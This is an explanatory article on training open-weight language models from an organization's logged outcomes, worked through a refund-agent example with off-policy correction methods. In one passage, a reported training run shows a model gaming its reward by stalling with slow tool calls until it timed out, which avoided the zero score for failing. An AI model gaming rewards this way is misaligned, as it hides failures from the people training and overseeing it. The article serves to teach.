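# Training open-weight models on an organization's own performance data

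## What training an open model on an organization's own results involves

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. An organization can train it on records of how well its own AI systems have done their work, such as which support tickets stayed closed and which code edits programmers kept. The aim is to make the behaviour that led to good results more likely. Nearly all of the methods are ones that AI developers already use to turn a raw model into a usable assistant. The unusual part is the training signal, which comes from the organization's ordinary operations.

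### A refund agent and its records

An online retailer might use a language model to handle refund requests. When a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked, the model looks up the order with one software tool, checks the retailer's refund rules with another, issues the refund with a third and writes to the customer. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps like this, calling tools and reading the results. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and tool result.

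The ticketing system also adds a status, usually days later. It marks the ticket resolved if the customer goes quiet, reopened if the customer writes again, and escalated if an employee has to take over. This status is the *logged outcome*. The trajectory may run to thousands of words, but the logged outcome is a single label for the whole attempt and doesn't show which step led to it.

The retailer has to turn each label into a number for training, say 1 for resolved and 0 for anything else. This number is the *reward*, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise it. Engineers call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability (unrelated to the retailer's refund policy). *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), treats the next word or word fragment as the action and all the text so far as the situation.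 With an agent, it is often easier to treat a whole message or tool call as the action. Suppose the refund agent checks the order before promising money in 60 tickets out of 100, and those tickets stay resolved more often than the other 40. Training should then make the agent check the order first more often.

All of this belongs to *post-training*, which covers any training after the first large pass over general text. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, sorts it into supervised fine-tuning, where the model practises reproducing example answers; training on human preferences; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning is the general name for trying actions and making the rewarded ones more probable. Its varieties differ mainly in who or what hands out the reward:

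- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, and their judgements supply the reward.
- With AI feedback, another language model does the judging, often against a written list of principles.
- A verifiable reward comes from a check that anyone can rerun, such as a software test that passes or fails.

A ticket's status does not fit neatly with these. It results from the customer's behaviour, but the customer never gave an opinion on the reply. It is a recorded fact, like a test result, but nobody can rerun it on a different reply to see what would have happened. Much of the difficulty in the methods below comes from this inability to test alternatives.

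### Why the weights have to change

The retailer has cheaper options than training the model. It can edit the prompt, the written instructions sent with every request, or add retrieval, software that searches the company's documents and pastes relevant passages into the request. Both change the model's input but not its weights, and an engineer can undo either in minutes.

*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that companies that trained their own models had mostly tried those options first. Lorica writes that retrieval suits information that changes or is too bulky to store in weights, while post-training can reshape behaviour. His clearest example is C3 AI, a business-software company whose in-house programming system does not appear in public training data. Retrieval alone produced a pass rate of 11 percent on the company's internal coding evaluation.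 Adding agents and tools raised the strongest commercial models to around 60 percent, but each response then took about two minutes. C3 AI published these figures itself, in a post explaining why it trains its own models. For a model handling refunds, a new 30-day return window belongs in a retrieved document because the policy may change. Training is better suited to correcting a habit of promising refunds before looking up the order.

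An external memory is a serious alternative to updating the weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept the weights frozen and gave the agent such a memory. After each conversation, the agent received a verdict of correct or incorrect and wrote a short rule that it could search for later. They tested it on 97 simulated bank-customer tasks with Mistral Large, an open-weight model. The verdict raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent with document retrieval alone, and showing the agent the right sequence of actions after a failure raised it to 2.6 times. The authors work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they were testing, and they list what weight updates require or risk: training infrastructure, the possible loss of old abilities as the model gains new ones, and new safety checks for every update. Their set-up favored memory in two ways.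 The agent met each task four times with its notes intact, so remembering the solution to the same case could count as learning, and the verdicts were always right, which no ticketing system can guarantee. Still, the experiment shows that an organization can learn from logged outcomes without changing the weights, though it needs access to them when it wants to change the policy itself.

Closed models do not give customers that access. Customers can only send text through the developer's interface and get text back. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they choose the methods and keep the resulting weights. Open weights remove that dependence, but some limits can remain. Gillin (2026) points out in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the developer of an open-weight model need not release its training data, source code or methods, and that the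 licence may restrict commercial use. According to Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*, licences range from the permissive MIT licence for DeepSeek's models to the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

### Four routes from records to a changed model

The most direct method is to train on the stored trajectories. In the simplest version, filtered imitation, the retailer keeps only the tickets that stayed resolved and trains the model to reproduce what the agent did in them. This requires no live customers or simulation. It is *off-policy* learning, meaning that something other than the current model produced the attempts, perhaps an older version or a human employee. But the records cover only what somebody tried. If the old agent never offered a replacement kettle, no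 ticket shows how customers would have responded.

Filtered imitation is closer to reinforcement learning than it seems. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that repeated rounds of deploying a model, filtering its traces and training on them are a special case of REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 or 0 and suitable weights on the traces. The paper presents this as a safety warning, because whoever decides which traces to keep is setting a reward, possibly without writing it down or noticing, and that reward can conflict with the model's safety training.

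A second way is to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the reward an output would receive, and then optimize the agent against its predictions. The pattern comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, whose three steps Lambert treats as the canonical recipe: imitate human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against it. The retailer would train its reward model on tickets instead of comparisons, to estimate from a conversation the chance that the ticket stays resolved. The agent would then write new replies to old requests and receive that estimate as its reward. This method can score replies that nobody ever sent, but the scores are guesses, and they are least reliable for replies unlike any in the records.

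The retailer can also rebuild old tickets as practice environments, each with a copy of the order database, a dummy payment tool and a simulated customer who has a cracked kettle. The agent attempts the same ticket many times and trains on its own attempts, which is called *on-policy* learning. Coding agents already learn this way. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes the dominant recipe, in which the model uses tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a working environment, until tests or graders certify the result. This suits software because a code repository can often be copied along with its tests. A refund desk is harder to reproduce because its logs show what the payment system returned but not how that system works.

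In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by having a language model simulate the missing system. Their framework, Trace2Env, compiles old traces into a "worldbook" of available actions, real examples of responses, and rules inferred from them, which the model uses to answer the agent. Some actions have effects that don't show up immediately. Deleting a file may produce no output, for example, but a later attempt to read that file has to fail. The simulator therefore records what has changed, and treats anything missing from the record as unknown rather than absent. In seven environments, including a terminal and a shopping site, the simulated responses matched real ones better than those from simpler prompting. In two text games, more of the agent's actions remained valid when the researchers replayed them in the real game. These tests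 measured how faithful the simulation is, not whether an agent trained in it would do better on the real system.

The last route updates the live model, rather than a copy, from its newest interactions. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that sends attempts made in daily use to a training process and loads the new weights while the agent keeps working. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task, which is easy in an environment that can be reset but impossible with a live customer, who makes each request only once. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies this case, using small self-hosted models that get one live attempt and one outcome per task. In one method from that work, the agent makes extra attempts in private, grades them itself and trains on the grades. This supplies the missing comparisons but replaces the customer's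 reaction with the model's own judgment. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses no numerical rewards and trains on the textual feedback that the agent's environment returns.

An organization can combine these methods. According to Lambert's summary, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, went through a round of reinforcement learning, then training to imitate filtered samples, then more reinforcement learning.

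### Why the practice spread in 2025 and 2026

Most accounts start with cost. The strongest closed models are priced for hard problems, and much agent work is easy. "Companies are chartering a jet to cross the street," Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin. In the same article, Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the support-software firm DevRev, said that open-weight and frontier models reach almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks, a claim based on a benchmark DevRev built. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, put the best open model in September three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60 percent of the price. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation work, and a refund desk does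 much of that kind of work. It also suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on their own users' feedback.

Control is the other standard reason, and its most vocal advocates are companies with something to sell. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, promotes open models as giving companies more control over data, intellectual property and deployment. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) reports a similar argument from Together AI, a cloud company that hosts open models. Fitz Nowlan of the software firm SmartBear gives a buyer's reasons in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026): lower cost, faster responses and the risk that an AI lab might launch a product competing with his own. The tools have also become easier to use. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division announced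 a managed service for open-weight models that requires neither deep machine-learning expertise nor large sets of labelled data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026).

Reports differ on how widely open-weight models are used. Gillin cites a report by Vercel, a web-hosting company, in which these models' share of the traffic through its AI gateway rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. Also in August, Kulp found such models "far from the norm" in large companies, and PwC's chief AI engineer told him that he did not see them in use at scale. Both can be true, because Vercel measures text passing through a developer's tool, while Kulp describes corporate IT departments. Neither gives the number of organizations that train the open models they run, which is surely much smaller than the number that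 run them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of this training depends largely on how good the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by finding how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

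The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November 2026. But a model two or three months behind the frontier can now do much more, which largely explains why training one for real work became worthwhile.

Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model, from June, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

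The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions no developer can train on. CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2. On a public test of software repairs, the model scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus scored 61 percent. A retailer's tickets are also a private test, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to how an open model will handle them before further training.

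## Turning business records into a reward

A ticketing system stores the messages, the refund and the final status, which a manager might want to read later. Training also needs details that nobody reads and that the system can record only at the moment the agent acts. If a retailer starts logging these details in June, it can do little with its May tickets except train a model to imitate the good ones.

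### What to store

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the surrounding program that assembles each prompt, runs the tools and shortens the conversation when it grows too long. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe an NVIDIA system that leaves the harness alone and places a relay between it and the model. The relay passes each request along and keeps a copy of what training will need. For the refund agent, the record of one model call should include:

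- the exact input and output as *tokens*, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes;
- the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote;
- a *loss mask*, which marks the tokens the model wrote itself, so that training adjusts those and ignores the customer's words and the database's replies;
- each tool call, with the result as the tool returned it at the time;
- the version of the model and the settings of the harness;
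- an identifier that links the call to a ticket.

The log should include tool results because databases change. If the agent refused a refund while a parcel was in transit, and the retailer looks up the order two weeks later, the parcel will have arrived and the refusal will look wrong. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues ran into this kind of error while building the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns from logged choices, and describe it in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). They also warn about overrides, such as when editors at the news site MSN pinned a story to the page. A typical system would record only the editors' choice, not the algorithm's. A supervisor who cancels a refund creates the same problem, so the log needs both the agent's decision and what finally happened.

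The harness settings matter because a model partly learns to work inside a particular harness. Xu and colleagues used the same method to train the same small Qwen model in four harnesses. Its score on a software-repair benchmark rose by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex and by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developer.

### Why a transcript is not enough

The same text can correspond to different tokens, so a saved transcript is an incomplete record of what the model generated. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model writes "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo". Software that converts the stored text back into tokens produces the single token "Hello", so training adjusts the probability of a token the model never generated.

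The harness introduces larger differences. It may store a tool call as structured data and write it out again with different spacing. According to *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, this step can even repair a malformed call, so training never corrects the mistake. Some reasoning models' templates delete earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, and LMSYS points out that many harnesses insert tool output as user messages, which would trigger the deletion.

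*Train What You Deploy*, a September 2026 paper from KunlunMeta, measures how such errors affect training. It studies KCoder, a coding agent already in production. KCoder calls its model to work on the user's task, but also to summarize old messages, write memory notes and start helper agents. An ordinary log mixes all these calls, as if each were a step towards solving the task.

KunlunMeta's engineers therefore made the training system generate every reply inside the running agent and store the exact tokens. One mode switches off the background calls, and an automated test fails if any remain. When the harness rewrites part of the history, the system compares the new version with the stored tokens. If they differ in a passage the model wrote, that passage stays as context but no longer counts towards training.

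The engineers then calculated the training update twice, once from the tokens whose origin they had verified and once from the full responses. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.076, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The full-response update was also 2.78 times as large. This is one diagnostic on one system, and the engineers did not train a second agent on the full responses to compare the results. KCoder's rewards also came from hidden software tests in a sandbox, but a refund agent has the same kind of harness, and the errors arise before any reward enters the calculation.

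*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that follows similar rules. The system excludes any history it cannot reliably match to the original tokens. For models that send different tokens through different parts of the network, it also records which sub-networks handled each token. Companies whose earlier agent ran on a closed model may be unable to recover this information. Microsoft notes in the documentation for its Agent-lightning training tool that OpenAI's public interface returns token probabilities but not token numbers.

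### Joining the outcome to the attempt

The ticket's status arrives days after the agent acts, so the logger can write a row at the time of the action and leave the reward blank. A later job can look up the ticket number and fill in the reward.

Somebody still has to decide which attempt a ticket's final status describes. Suppose the agent answers on Monday, the customer complains again on Thursday, and a second answer solves the problem. The ticket is marked resolved even though Monday's answer failed. If an employee took over on Thursday, crediting the agent for the resolution would reward it for giving up.

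Timing can also distort the data. A happy customer may write "thanks" within the hour, while a customer whose money never arrives may take a week to complain. If the retailer trains each night on whatever tickets have a label, recent successes will outnumber recent failures. Agarwal and colleagues saw this with news articles, where quick clicks on clickbait temporarily biased the system towards it. Their logger holds every event for the same length of time before releasing it to the learner. The retailer could hold every ticket for 14 days, but its training data would then always be at least two weeks old.

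Some outcomes are missing because something broke. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Raymond Feng described two training runs in which the way such cases were handled changed the model's behaviour. In one, the system discarded attempts that ran out of time, so a model facing a hard problem could make many slow tool calls until it hit the limit and avoid the zero it would have received for failing. In the other, network faults broke about 10 percent of tool calls, any of which could give an attempt a zero. The model's responses became steadily shorter because each extra call was another chance to fail, although the reward did not mention length.

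Whether to drop a broken attempt or score it as a failure depends on whether the agent could have caused the fault. The KCoder engineers checked each practice task before the agent started and found 6.9 percent of them invalid, mostly because the starting state was wrong. Discarding those tasks is safe because the agent had not yet acted. A retailer can also drop tickets from an afternoon when the payment system was down for everyone, but it should keep a ticket that the agent left unfinished.

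### One result, many steps

Even a correct label covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps produced the result. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, reports that agents typically take 10 to more than 100 turns per attempt. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

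The simplest method is to give every step the same credit for the outcome. If a ticket fails because of a rude closing message, training also makes the correct order lookup less likely. These errors partly cancel over thousands of tickets because lookups appear more often in successes than in failures. However, a single label provides less information about each step as the trajectory gets longer.

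Many newer methods try to be more selective. *TRACE* (2026) divides a trajectory at its tool calls and estimates credit for each turn. But *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), which studied agents whose work a program checks at the end by inspecting a database or files, found that spreading the final result evenly over the turns worked better than concentrating it on turns that seemed to make progress. In 98 percent of real attempts, the only turn with visible progress was the final one, which wrote the changes, so the earlier lookups received no credit. A control that shuffled the credit among turns showed that the concentration itself caused the damage, rather than a poor choice of turn. A refund desk would probably have the same problem, since the payment is the most visible step in its records. The same tests found that a reward based only on success or failure was harmful, which is a problem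 for a retailer whose ticketing system records little else.

Zhang defines a step's credit more strictly, as the difference in average results between taking that step and taking a stated alternative, starting from exactly the same situation and continuing in the same way afterward. This comparison can be run in a sandbox but not with a live customer. Zhang proves that without it, a text log may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt.

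The proof carries over to the refund desk. Suppose half the callers are in a hurry, which the employee can hear but the log does not record. The employee refunds the hurried callers at once and checks the order first for the patient ones, and every ticket ends well. The log would be the same in two different cases. In one, immediate refunds would have satisfied everybody, but checking would have lost the hurried callers. In the other, checking would have satisfied everybody, but immediate refunds would have gone wrong for the patient callers.

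### Why raw success rates mislead

The same difficulty affects even a simple comparison of two behaviours. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 tickets are easy, such as a cracked kettle with a photograph attached, and 400 are hard, such as a missing parcel that the courier lists as delivered. The old agent sometimes checks the order first (behaviour A), mostly on hard tickets, and sometimes refunds at once (behaviour B).

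| | Easy tickets resolved | Hard tickets resolved | Success rate in the log | Success rate if used on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: check the order first | 95 of 100 (95%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 68.75% | 81% |
| B: refund at once | 450 of 500 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 81.7% | 70% |

Checking first does better on both easy and hard tickets, but it looks 13 points worse in the log because the agent used it mainly where success was unlikely. The last column applies each behaviour's rates to the full mix of tickets. For A, that is 95 percent of 600 plus 60 percent of 400, or 810.

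Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they call a factor such as difficulty, which affects both the choice and the result, a *confounder*. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the paradox with a medical study of kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83 percent, but surgery did better when small and large stones were compared separately. Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones.

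The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, found the same pattern in the company's search engine, Bing. People clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the top one had a high predicted click rate. When the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted rate, the relationship reversed in both groups. The likely confounder was the searcher's intention to buy something, which logs don't record directly.

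In the refund log, confounding can make training reinforce the worse habit. Of the 765 resolved tickets, 275 used behaviour A, checking first. A model that imitates those tickets but can't tell easy ones from hard ones will check first 36 percent of the time, down from 40 percent in the original log. If the customer's message reveals the difficulty, training on the same tickets moves the model toward the better habit, though slowly. Checking first rises from 16.7 to 17.4 percent on easy tickets and from 75 to 82 percent on hard ones.

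### Reweighting the log

If the retailer knows how likely the old agent was to choose each behaviour, it can correct the comparison. Let $x$ be a ticket, $a$ a behaviour and $\bar r(x,a)$ the average reward when the agent uses that behaviour on that ticket. The old agent chose $a$ with probability $p(a\mid x)$, and a proposed new policy would choose it with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. The retailer wants the average reward under the new policy, $V(\pi)$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ leaves the quantity unchanged:

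$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]$$

The expression on the right is an average over choices that the old agent actually made, so the retailer can estimate it from $n$ logged tickets:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

The logged probability $p_i$ is the *propensity*, and the fraction is the importance weight, which many training algorithms also use in their updates. For a policy that always checks first, the weight is $1/p_i$ on tickets where the old agent checked and zero on the others. The factor $1/p_i$ gives *inverse propensity weighting* its name.

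In the example, the agent checked first on 100 of 600 easy tickets, a propensity of 1/6, so each of those tickets counts six times. On hard tickets the propensity was 3/4, so each counts 4/3 times. The 95 easy successes therefore count as 570 and the 180 hard ones as 240, for a total of 810 out of 1,000, or 81 percent. For behaviour B, the weights are 6/5 for easy tickets and 4 for hard ones, and the weighted successes are 540 and 160, for a total of 700 out of 1,000, or 70 percent. Both percentages match the true rates on the full mix of tickets.

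Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used this estimate to learn a new policy from old logs. They assume that the system stored the propensity when it made the choice. With a language model, finding the propensity takes extra work because the stored token probabilities give the chance of one exact message, and "check the order first" can be worded in many ways. The retailer could estimate it by running the old model several times on the same ticket and counting how often it checks the order first, which is another reason to keep the old model version.

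### Where the correction fails

If nobody recorded either the difficulty or the propensity, the retailer can weight only by the overall frequencies, which are 40 percent for checking first and 60 percent for refunding at once. This gives the same misleading rates as the log, 68.75 and 81.7 percent. A propensity stored at the time would avoid this even without a record of difficulty, because it already reflects whatever in the ticket influenced the model. If an employee decided by a caller's tone of voice, there is no propensity to store.

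The estimate is also unreliable for choices the old agent never made. If it had never refunded at once on a hard ticket, the sum for B would contain only the 540 from easy tickets. The estimate would be 54 percent, as if every hard ticket had failed. If the retailer instead counted failures and tried to minimize them, B would look perfect on hard tickets. Swaminathan and Joachims show that a policy scored this way can get the best possible result by avoiding every choice in the log, and that more data from an agent that never tries an action cannot fix the problem.

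Rare choices also make the estimate unstable. If the agent had refunded at once on only one hard ticket out of 400, that ticket would have a weight of 400, and a single customer would move the estimate by 40 percentage points. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights, accepting some bias for a steadier estimate, and penalize policies whose estimates vary widely. Bottou and colleagues discard the tickets with extreme weights and separately calculate how much uncertainty this could add. If most of the uncertainty comes from the discarded tickets, the organization needs data with more variety in the agent's choices, and collecting more of the same data will not help.

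### Doubly robust estimates and deliberate randomization

A reward model's predictions offer another way to fill the gaps, though some will be wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. They start from the predicted reward and add a weighted correction wherever the log contains a real result:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

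Here $\hat r(x_i,\pi)$ is the predicted reward for what the new policy would do on ticket $i$, and $\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ is the predicted reward for what the old agent did.

Suppose the reward model has learned only the raw rate and predicts 68.75 percent for every ticket where the agent checks first. On easy tickets it predicts 68.75 successes, and the log has 95. The difference is 26.25, which adds 157.5 when weighted by six. On hard tickets it predicts 206.25 successes and the log has 180, which subtracts 35 after weighting. The net correction is 122.5 tickets in 1,000, or 12.25 points, which raises the estimate to exactly 81 percent.

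The estimate also stays at 81 percent if the reward model is right and the propensities are wrong, because the differences then average out to zero. The bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it disappears when either one is zero. If both the reward model and the propensities leave out difficulty, the estimate goes back to 68.75 percent.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets. They hid the score of every answer except one chosen at random, then used the full set of scores to calculate the true value of each policy. The reward model alone was badly biased. Weighting alone and the combined method were unbiased, as theory predicts when the propensities are known, and the combined method's estimates varied less.

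Randomizing on purpose is a more dependable remedy. The simplest scheme that Agarwal and colleagues describe usually follows the system's normal policy but occasionally picks an action at random and records the probability. If the refund agent flipped a coin between A and B on one ticket in ten, each behaviour would have at least a 5 percent chance on every ticket, so no weight could exceed 20. The coin flip would not depend on a ticket's difficulty, whether or not that difficulty was recorded. Randomizing would give some customers the worse behaviour and send some refunds to people who should not get them, so the retailer would probably restrict the experiment to cheap orders.

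Randomizing decisions can do little harm to a business. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the score that an advertisement needed to appear above Bing's search results, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used this log to predict what would happen at other thresholds. Their predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18 percent lower. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. Meta removed much of the confounding another way, by training an advertising model on pairs of ads that differed only in their text.

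### Outcomes that take a year

The retailer may care more about whether the customer is still buying a year later than about whether a ticket closes. Waiting a year for each reward is impractical, so the retailer can instead use a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome based on things it can measure soon.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) defines a surrogate index as the expected long-term outcome given a person's short-term outcomes and what was known about them beforehand. Suppose that, in old records, 50 percent of customers who ordered again within a month were still customers a year later, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If a new agent raises the share who order again from 30 to 40 percent in a randomized trial, the predicted share remaining after a year rises from 29 to 32 percent, an estimated long-term effect of 3 percentage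 points.

The calculation relies on three assumptions. Assignment to the new agent must be random, or as good as random once the retailer accounts for what it knew beforehand. The agent's whole effect on loyalty must pass through the short-term measures. The link between those measures and loyalty must be the same in the old records as in the trial. An agent that hands out vouchers would violate the last two, because it would bring customers back for one cheap order without making them loyal.

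One test of the idea used data from a job-training programme in California. It hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from three others. Using six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to training, because it used an index to choose a policy. After the first month of data, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

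Companies that run many experiments trust simpler measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. The participants struggled to find a better measure than the short-term version of the outcome they cared about, and they thought effects rarely changed from good to bad over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of 200 trials. The exceptions the paper reports involved content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from gamers. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, for instance, people initially spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more.

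The participants distrusted indices built from ordinary records. Keen customers both reorder quickly and stay for years, so the records exaggerate what a quick reorder achieves. In a 21-month advertising trial at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on such records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, in which a change raises short-term engagement and lowers long-term retention. This evidence also comes from evaluating changes that people designed for reasons other than raising the index. A training algorithm searches for whatever raises the index, so it is more likely to find cases where the index is wrong.

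### Which records an organization may use

A refund conversation contains names, addresses and sometimes health or financial details, and the customer did not write it to train a model. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin to other businesses, has published its rules for training on such conversations in *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025). It trains its own models, all built on open-weight ones, on Fin's past conversations. Before training, it removes details that identify people or client companies, and it does not use conversations with human support staff.

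Intercom automatically leaves out several groups of clients, including those with a US health-privacy agreement, data hosted in Europe or Australia, a trial account, or a contract negotiated before September 2025. Other clients can opt out, and Intercom says it will process each request within 30 days and then stop using that client's data to create further training data. This promise does not cover models it has already trained. The policy lets the business that bought Fin opt out, but not the person who wrote the message.

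Excluding European clients and older negotiated contracts for privacy reasons may also leave training data that does not resemble the conversations the model will later handle. Removing names conflicts with keeping exact tokens, because a transcript with "[name]" in place of "Maria" is no longer the input the model received. Filtered imitation can tolerate this change, but a method that relies on the stored probabilities has to account for it.

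The retailer also needs to check whether a closed model wrote the old agent's replies, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. A refund agent for one shop barely competes with either company. A firm that sells support agents to others is more likely to be restricted, depending on the wording of its contract. It could avoid the problem by keeping only the customers' messages from those tickets and having an open-weight model write new replies, but the old outcomes would not directly measure the quality of the new replies.

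## Training algorithms that learn from scored records

A retailer with a usable log and permission to train on it still needs a training algorithm, a rule for turning rewards into changes in the model's weights. These algorithms differ mainly in how much of the record they use. The simplest uses only the text of successful tickets. Others also use failed tickets, stored token probabilities, several attempts at the same task, or the customer's written complaints.

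In the formulas below, $x$ is a ticket, $y$ is the agent's output on it, and $r$ is the reward. The behaviour policy that produced the log is $\mu$, and the policy in training is $\pi$. A model's probability for a whole output is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, which is tiny for anything longer than a sentence. Algorithms therefore work with its logarithm, the *log-probability*, which is zero for an output the model is certain to write and falls towards minus infinity as the output's probability approaches zero.

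### Copying the successes

Filtered imitation raises the log-probability of every output that earned a reward of 1:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{i:\,r_i=1}\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Each training step makes all the tokens of a resolved ticket a little more likely. The sum of their log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) attributes the stability of such methods to this limit. The paper also describes two drawbacks. On difficult tasks most of the log goes unused because successes are scarce, and training only by imitation keeps the model close to $\mu$, the policy that produced the log.

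Staying close to the old agent's behavior is a poor result if that agent was worse than the new model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to reproduce the assistant's replies in a set of real conversations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares replies, fell from 37.9 to 18.9 percent. The researchers had not removed the bad conversations, and users showed some dissatisfaction in more than half of all the conversations. Filtering would probably have helped, but some of the replies came from models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Qwen3-4B may have had little to learn from even the good ones.

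### Weighting each ticket by its advantage

The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus a *baseline*, the reward that one would expect on a ticket of that kind. Advantage-weighted imitation copies every ticket, but copies the better-than-expected ones more strongly:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad A_i=r_i-b(x_i)$$

Here $b(x_i)$ is the baseline, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more uneven.

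In the earlier example's log of 1,000 tickets, the old agent resolved 545 of 600 easy tickets and 220 of 400 hard ones, so the baselines are 0.91 and 0.55. With $\beta=0.5$, an easy success has a weight of 1.20 and a hard success 2.46, while failures have weights of 0.16 and 0.33. Suppose the model cannot distinguish easy tickets from hard ones when the customer writes, but the retailer can once the courier has reported back. Filtered imitation, as shown earlier, would cut the share of tickets on which the agent checks first from 40 to 36 percent. Training with these weights would raise it to 47 percent. Part of the rise comes from hard tickets counting for more overall. If the weights are rescaled so that each kind of ticket keeps its original share of the log, the agent checks first on 42.5 percent of tickets, which is still an improvement on 40 percent.

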